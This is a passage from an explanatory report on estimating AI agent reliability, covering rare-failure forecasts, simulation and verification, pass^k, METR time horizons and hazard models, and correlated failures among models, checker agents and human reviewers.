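The forecasts rely on future requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes, for example because attackers adapt. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A new kind of failure that first appears in one request in ten million would not show up in the ten highest results from a test of 1,000 requests.

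Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance sampling estimates and found them reliable on requests they had held back. But they split a set of paraphrases at random, so many of the held-back requests were new wordings of requests in the test set. A real deployment would also include requests on new subjects.

### Accelerated tests and simulation

Manufacturers often test electronics at high temperatures to make them age faster. For failures with an activation energy E, the acceleration factor is

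exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of use. The calculation applies only if heat speeds up the same failures that occur in normal use. If the casing melts at 125°C, the test says nothing about how long the chip will last at 55°C.

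Pan and colleagues list three ways to accelerate tests of AI systems: using the systems more intensively, giving them harder or corrupted inputs, or putting them in a harsher environment. Harder inputs have no general formula like the one for temperature. Nobody knows, for example, how many ordinary requests are equivalent to one request with ten spelling mistakes. Unless testers know how often such requests occur in ordinary use, they cannot turn the result into a failure rate.

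The forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a search for a comparable rule. The method is to measure failures in a blended version of the model that fails more often, then extrapolate to the original. According to the post, the fitted relationship is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

Simulation lets developers collect far more experience than they could in the field. According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2020 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If 10 billion simulated miles contained no fatality and the simulator were perfect, they would bound the fatality rate at 3 in 10 billion miles. But

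field failure rate = rate from situations the simulator reproduces + rate from situations it omits or gets wrong,

and simulated miles limit only the first term. Twenty million clean miles on the road would limit the total, but only to 1.5 fatalities per 10 million miles, a bound 500 times higher.

Before using a failure rate from simulation to estimate the rate in real use, developers need to show that situations occur in the simulator about as often as in reality, or correct for the difference. They must also show that the system receives realistic inputs, that other people and machines react realistically to what it does, and that the simulator detects the failures that matter. The most convincing check is to use the simulator to predict the failure rate for a new place or period, then compare the prediction with the observed rate.

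Suppose a simulator predicts that a customer service agent will fail in 3% of conversations, and the agent then fails in 31 of 1,000 real ones. That result supports the simulator's predictions about common failures but provides almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Developers can check a simulator directly only on failures common enough to observe in the field, which are the ones they least need it for. Zhao and colleagues use simulation more cautiously, as one source of the confidence an assessor has before road testing.

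### Formal verification

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification can prove a property for every input in a stated range. Suppose a tiny neural network with two artificial neurons receives a car's speed x, scaled from 0 to 1, and sets the braking force y:

y = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, x − 1).

For any x from 0 to 1, the first term is between 1 and 3 and the second is 0, so the braking force is at least 1 for infinitely many possible speeds. Verification programs apply similar reasoning to larger networks, though the calculations get much harder with size. A proof that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer uses the same kind of reasoning.

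This proof does not give a failure rate, because it covers only speeds from 0 to 1. If a faulty sensor reports −1, the braking force is 0. The chance that the network fails to brake is at most the chance of an input outside the range, which engineers still have to measure. A practical advantage of verification is that they can do this without deciding the correct output for each input. If 3,000 independent readings all fall inside the range, then by the rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 fall outside it.

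The larger difficulty is stating the right property to prove. A proof that the brakes engage does not show that the car stops in time. Nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like, or of a helpful answer, so engineers cannot prove that a vision system always recognizes pedestrians or that a chatbot always answers helpfully.

Even for conventional software, a proof that a program is correct leaves some doubt. Zhao's thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (2016), attributes this doubt to possible errors in the proving software and the formal specification. Zhao therefore uses proofs to support a probability that a program is fault-free.

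### Evidence about the development process

Assessors of safety-critical software also examine how developers built it, including their design reviews, tests and analysis of the code. Good practice makes serious faults less likely, but there is no established way to convert evidence of good practice into a number. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 requires more demanding evidence for higher safety levels without specifying how much confidence that evidence should give.

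The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence, including the quality of the development process, justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the wider plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler backup system could be relied on more. Regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and extensive code analysis.

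Engineers later ran extensive tests that represented real operating conditions, and the results supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands with high confidence. Defenders of process evidence can cite this as a case where testing confirmed a judgement. But it is only one case, and the rate was high enough to test, since about 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to show 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. It does not show that assessors can judge a rate of one in a billion from development records.

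Defenders can also reply that process evidence can contribute to a failure rate without having to produce one by itself. In conservative Bayesian inference, it can support the initial confidence that operating experience then strengthens or weakens. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing much of that confidence on a separate safety system that does not use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods because its task is relatively simple. But it can prevent an accident only if it detects the danger when the learned system makes a mistake.

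## Repeated runs and long tasks

If testers run each task once, two very different agents can both score about 90%. Agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to reconcile its till every evening. Agent A gets it wrong about one evening in ten, and the owner can't predict which. With agent B, there is a 90% chance that it gets every evening right and a 10% chance that it gets every evening wrong, so an owner who checks the first few results will know whether to use it. Running the task again usually fixes a failure by agent A but never one by agent B.

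### All five runs, or at least one

The measure pass^k is the probability that all of k repeated runs of the same task succeed. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i and the runs are independent,

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks.

For five runs, agent A's pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Agent B's is 0.9 × 1⁵ + 0.1 × 0⁵, or 90%.

Developers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where a program can pick out the successful run, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k is more useful for a customer who gets only one attempt or needs the same job done correctly every week.

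| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |

Running each task twice is enough to tell these agents apart. Over 100 tasks, agent A would succeed once and fail once on about 18, while agent B would get the same result both times on every task.

The best estimate of pass^k from n runs of a task is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is too high on average. Raising an agent's overall success rate across tasks to the power k treats every agent like agent A, so it understates pass^k whenever some tasks are harder than others.

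Real agents fall between the two extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50% and its pass^5 is 34%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^5 of 3%.

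### Why the same prompt gives different results

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Even at zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different answers, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation, which can vary between runs.

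If a computer keeps only three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors keep more figures but add up millions of numbers, and the order can change with how they divide the work and how many other customers' requests they are processing at the time. The differences usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

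An agent amplifies these differences, because one changed word in a search query can bring back different web pages and lead to a different plan. Its environment can also change between runs, for instance if a website goes down. Developers of many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not let users set the temperature, so those models may also choose their tokens partly at random.

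### Consistency across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, whose severity weights came up earlier, ran the most detailed study of these variations. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known labelling errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

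The study divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures between them.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared outcomes, sequences of actions and costs across the five runs | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed data formats | Most agents coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
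| Predictability | Asked each agent after the task how confident it was | Stated confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA it did not get better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade their severity | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

To score the consistency of outcomes, let p̂ be an agent's success rate over the five runs of a task. The variance of a single run is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from one gives

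consistency = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²,

and the researchers average this over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 3–2 split scores 0.04. With many runs, agent A from the start of this section would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. Five runs give agent A about 0.71 on average, because some of its unreliable tasks happen to produce five successes.

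The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety. It rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy improved much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

That finding is consistent with agents failing less often than they did two years ago, because the researchers designed the score to be independent of accuracy. An agent that goes from solving 40% of tasks to 80% can keep the same score, even though its failures have fallen by two-thirds. Under the engineering definition of reliability, the probability of performing as required, that agent's reliability has doubled.

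The consistency measure can fall when an agent improves. An agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score. If an agent's chance of success on each task rises from 10% to 50%, its score drops from 0.64 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues' explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Reporting pass^k alongside accuracy avoids the problem, since an agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero.

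The study has other limits. It included only 26 airline tasks, so a single task can change the airline results by nearly four percentage points. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might change the results. A language model judged safety, and the weights in the overall score are a matter of choice. The researchers also warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents that people run at higher temperatures. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so the version published in 2026 is the better source for that figure.

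Stronger models have come out since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This is evidence about the quality of the models' work, but not about how much their results vary between runs.

### Task length in place of operating time

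Engineers measure a disk drive's reliability by the hours it runs before it breaks. An AI agent works on separate tasks, and a longer task usually gives it more chances to go wrong, so task length takes the place of operating time. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability.

To measure horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it relies on estimates or on the times of people checking the tasks. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

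chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, so an agent with that horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a 1,000-hour task, since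 a thousand people could do them separately.

*30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that the longest 50% horizon had reached 17 hours by April 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours.

These figures are very uncertain, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks that agents fail. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those.

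METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models still did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

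Horizons on everyday work can be far shorter. Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI published about their employees' use of AI, and finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's professionals take. A good deal of the gap remains, probably in large part because real requests are messy. A company that wants to know the horizon for its own work has to measure it on its own tasks.

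### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the exponential model again, with task length in place of running time:

chance of success = e^(−λt).

At the 50% horizon, T₅₀, the chance is one half, so λ = ln 2 / T₅₀. Substituting this and solving for the length at which the chance is p gives

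Tₚ / T₅₀ = ln p / ln 0.5.

A single measured horizon then determines all the others. The last column shows them for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 seconds |

Each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so agents would need about two more years to reach the same task length with each extra nine. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, they would need about 13 months.

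A natural explanation for the model is that a task is a chain of steps and the agent must get every step right, so the chances of success at each step multiply. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This assumes that the agent cannot recover from its mistakes, whereas a person might notice on Tuesday that a figure from Monday was wrong and correct it.

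Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which is close to the 0.32 expected under a constant failure rate, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, fits much less well. METR's first estimates for it, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. That ratio is 0.09, whereas under a constant failure rate the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half.

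### Do agents become safer as they go?

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely. The shape k sets how the hazard rate, or chance of failing in the next moment, changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate rises if k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as in new equipment whose weak units fail early.

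Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. They persuaded Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). He estimates that k is typically about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for humans.

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones. For example, suppose both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, but the first has k = 1 and the second has k = 0.6. The first succeeds on 25% of 20-hour tasks and 93% of one-hour tasks, while the second succeeds on 35% and 84%. As the required success rate rises above 50%, the second agent's horizon shrinks by a larger factor, and at 99% it is 31 seconds, compared with 8.7 minutes for the first.

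The data don't show which curve to use for short tasks. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. The two curves are close around 50%, where there are plenty of successes and failures, and diverge where failures are rare. For similar reasons, METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

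### Why the curve cannot settle the question

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard like the one in Hamilton's curve, even if the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 99% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The hazard across all tasks then falls over time, although it is constant within each task.

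| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Constant hazard, starting from 74.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 2 hours | 98% | 25% | 62% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 96% | 6% | 51% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 0.4% | 46% | 9% |

The overall success rate falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones. An analyst who saw only the "all tasks" column might conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes as it goes on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

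Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no horizon curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a rising hazard. The proof uses a model in which each task has its own difficulty and the hazard within a task follows a Weibull curve with shape k. Given a suitable mixture of difficulties, any k at or above METR's β can produce exactly the same horizon curve. With a β of 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). Testing more tasks would make the estimated curve more precise but would not distinguish between these cases. In one simulation with a constant hazard within every task, fitting a Weibull curve to single runs gave a shape of 0.53, which an analyst could easily mistake for a strongly falling hazard.

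### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps because the difficulty is the same both times. Succeeding twice at a one-hour task means getting past the same hazards twice. If the hazard is constant, this is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. So pass^2 at one hour should equal the ordinary success rate at two hours. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is more dangerous than the first, and pass^2 at one hour will match the ordinary success rate at some length shorter than two hours. In Ruiqi Zhao's model,

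pass^2 at length t = ordinary success rate at length 2^(1/k) × t.

If pass^2 on one-hour tasks matches the single-run success rate on 85-minute tasks, k is 2 and the hazard is rising. If it matches the rate on three-hour tasks, k is 0.63 and the hazard is falling.

He applied this to METR's two public sets of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks, many of them in both. A 1/k above one means a falling hazard, and no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one. In the older set, the intervals for the five most capable models all lay entirely below one, which points to a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimated 1/k of 0.30 means that succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as hard as succeeding once at a 74-minute task.

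The newer set gives a weaker result. The interval was below one for nine of the ten most capable models when he used all pairs of runs, but for none of them when he used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

These results depend on several assumptions that the data cannot check.

- Runs of the same task must be independent. If a server fault ruins several runs at once, they will agree more often than they should, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs that METR had started at different times, which was possible for all five of the leading models in the older set but only five of the ten in the newer one. Three of those five still had intervals below one.
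- The mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. If METR's long tasks are unusually hard for their length, the comparison between lengths goes wrong.
- The choice of which tasks to run again must not depend on how difficult they are in a way that changes with length.
- METR's log-logistic curve must describe the overall success rates correctly. The conclusion about the direction of the hazard does not need the Weibull shape, but it does need this.

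Even if all of these hold, a k above 1 could have two explanations. Mistakes may build up during a task, so that the hazard rises at later steps. Or the difficulty of tasks for the agent may grow faster than the time they take people. The first explanation assumes that an eight-hour task begins like a one-hour task and then continues, which is doubtful because a one-hour bug fix and an eight-hour project are different kinds of work. Giving agents the same task at several lengths would test the two explanations directly.

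Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with artificial tasks, such as following a chain of links in which each link reveals only the next. Qwen2.5-72B always completed chains of two and four steps, but completed chains of eight steps 87% of the time and chains of 16 only 13% of the time. If the chance of failure per step were constant, an agent that completes eight steps 87% of the time should complete 16 about 76% of the time, so the chance of failure per step was much higher in the second half of the chain. Across four kinds of task and nine models, however, a constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 cases.

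Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as a sign of rising hazard. But the share would fall even if the chance of a first mistake never changed, because an agent that has made a mistake and not recovered will get most later steps wrong. Most of the nine models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may recover better.

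### Horizons that require four successes

Users may want to know how far they can rely on an agent to succeed repeatedly. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría recalculated METR's 50% horizon using a stricter test, the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on all four runs. Ruiqi Zhao reports that this shortened the horizon by an average factor of 2.33 on the older set of tasks and 2.39 on the newer one. A ten-hour horizon would shrink to a little over four hours.

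The factor shows where agents fall between the two extremes at the start of this section. If agents always or never succeeded on each task, like agent B, four runs would have the same result as one and the horizon would not shrink. If every task of a given length were equally difficult and the hazard were constant, succeeding in all four runs would be as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, and the horizon would shrink by a factor of four.

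Other researchers cited in Zhao's paper also found that tasks of the same length differ a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Moss allowed for these differences and calculated that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task or the average over all tasks. A company that sends an agent a stream of new tasks needs the average, while one that repeats a few tasks can learn far more by running those tasks several times.

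### Quoting an MTBF for an agent

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. This equals T₅₀ / ln 2, or about 1.44 times the 50% horizon T₅₀, so a ten-hour horizon gives an MTBF of about 14.4 hours.

A vendor who advertised "an MTBF of 14 hours" on this basis would mislead most buyers, partly because the hours are human working hours. An agent that does ten hours of human work in two would fail after an average of about 2.9 hours on the clock. Comparing that agent with a slower one by clock time would also penalise it for working faster.

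The figure also depends heavily on the assumed success curve, because the mean is the area under that curve and much of the area comes from long tasks that nobody has tested.

| Curve with a 50% horizon of 10 hours | Mean task length to failure | Chance of failing a 6-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14.4 hours | 0.7% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 28 hours | 4.3% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Infinite | 2.5% |

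The log-logistic mean is infinite when β is 1 or less because the curve falls so slowly that the area under it grows without limit. In Ruiqi Zhao's fits to METR's newer data, β was 1 or less for nine of the ten most capable models. The infinite mean comes from extending the curve to tasks of any length, so the mean is a poor summary here. A finite mean can mislead too, since the Weibull agent has twice the MTBF of the constant-hazard agent but fails six times as often on short tasks, which are the ones a careful company would give it.

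A mean time between failures (MTBF) makes more sense as a description of a particular workload. If a company sends an agent 2,000 mixed requests over 400 hours of use and 20 fail, one failure per 20 hours is a fair summary of that record. But the figure depends on the mix of requests, and it can't be used to tell whether the agent failed 20 times on one request it can never handle or once each on 20 requests it usually handles.

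Success rates at a stated task length are more useful to a buyer. A vendor could say, for example, that its agent completes 97% of invoice corrections that take a bookkeeper ten minutes, and that it gets 91% of them right every time in five runs. The buyer can check both numbers by running the agent five times on each invoice in a sample of its own.

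## Backups, second opinions and human review

A company whose agent gets 1% of refunds wrong may add a second agent to check the first, or a clerk to approve every refund. If the checker also fails on 1% of refunds, only one refund in 10,000 (1% of 1%) will go wrong, but only if the agent and the checker fail independently.

### Multiplying failure rates

For two components with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂,

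P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance,

where the covariance is the correlation between their failures multiplied by √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)). For two 1% components that fail independently, the covariance is zero and both fail on 1 task in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.0099, or 0.00297, and both fail on about 31 tasks in 10,000.

Correlation matters more as components become more reliable. If each component fails once in a million tasks, the same correlation of 0.3 makes joint failures about 300,000 times as common as they would be if the components failed independently.

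Correlation has a different effect when both components have to work, as when one agent gathers data and another writes the report. Two independent components that each succeed 99% of the time will both succeed 98.0% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises this to 98.3%, because more of the failures fall on the same tasks. Multiplying the individual rates as if failures were independent therefore slightly overestimates the failure rate of a chain, but greatly underestimates that of a system with a backup.

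Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose each component fails on 1% of tasks, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as an outdated price list. Two components will then both fail on about 10.8 tasks in 10,000. Three will all fail on about 10.0, and adding more can't bring the figure below 10.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

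In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Ideally, the teams make different mistakes. People are experimenting with this method again now that language models have made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

In the best-known test of the idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

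Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but these coincided 325 times, even though the correlation between them was only about 0.22.

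Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow diverse solutions. In their own later study, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

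Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. They said the 200 cases were only an entry check after the students' own testing. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later studied 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

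The reply is convincing on independence, but voting still helped. In the original experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a vote among three failed on about 0.004%, a roughly seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 0.0001%. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

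### When language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A shared developer raised agreement by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs.

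More recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across six leading models, the errors of two models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In this study, getting a second opinion from another company's model therefore added little independence.

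The correlation between these leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong more often. On one dataset, adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% from GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, the mixed group did best.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote it.

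In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard warnings, then combined their answers by vote. In 90 runs, the best model made no mistakes and the vote made one. Voting protected against choosing a bad model, since it corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. The remaining failure occurred when a server error removed one model and the other two had to agree. The program that combines the answers can therefore fail too, and the system can't fail less often than that program does. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

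Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths questions to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 got the same 17 questions (5.2%) wrong, so no method that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted that they would all fail on 2.3% of questions. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 questions, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

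Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of task and two groups of three models.

| Kind of task | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half the tasks and each pair fails together on a quarter, the rate expected if failures were independent. But a majority of the models fail on 25% of tasks in group 1 and 75% in group 2.

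### Two agents on one model

Companies often have one agent check another that runs on the same model with a different prompt. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with ordinary code. In the basic version, one agent handed its work to another, and both ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

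The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%.

This could be partly because the second agent received bad work from the first. But strong correlations also appeared in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output.

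Replacing the second agent's model with Google's Gemma reduced joint failures from 36.3% to only 33.1%. A smaller model from Mistral raised them to 38.2% because it failed more often overall. After adjusting for the different failure rates, using a different model reliably weakened the association between the two agents' failures, but using a different vendor brought no consistent further benefit. These were small models that failed on more than a third of tasks, so the percentages may not apply to leading models.

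### Human reviewers

A human reviewer can miss an AI error or replace a correct output with a wrong one. If the AI's error rate is p, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors and spoils a share w of the correct outputs, then

final error rate = p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × w.

Suppose a clerk checks invoices that an AI system has filled in, and spoils 0.5% of the correct ones.

| AI error rate | Share of errors the clerk corrects | Final error rate |
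|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.45% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.69% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.51% |

If the company replaces a 10% system with a 2% system and the clerk becomes less careful, as in the third row, customers receive slightly more wrong invoices than before. In the last row, the clerk makes the invoices five times as likely to be wrong.

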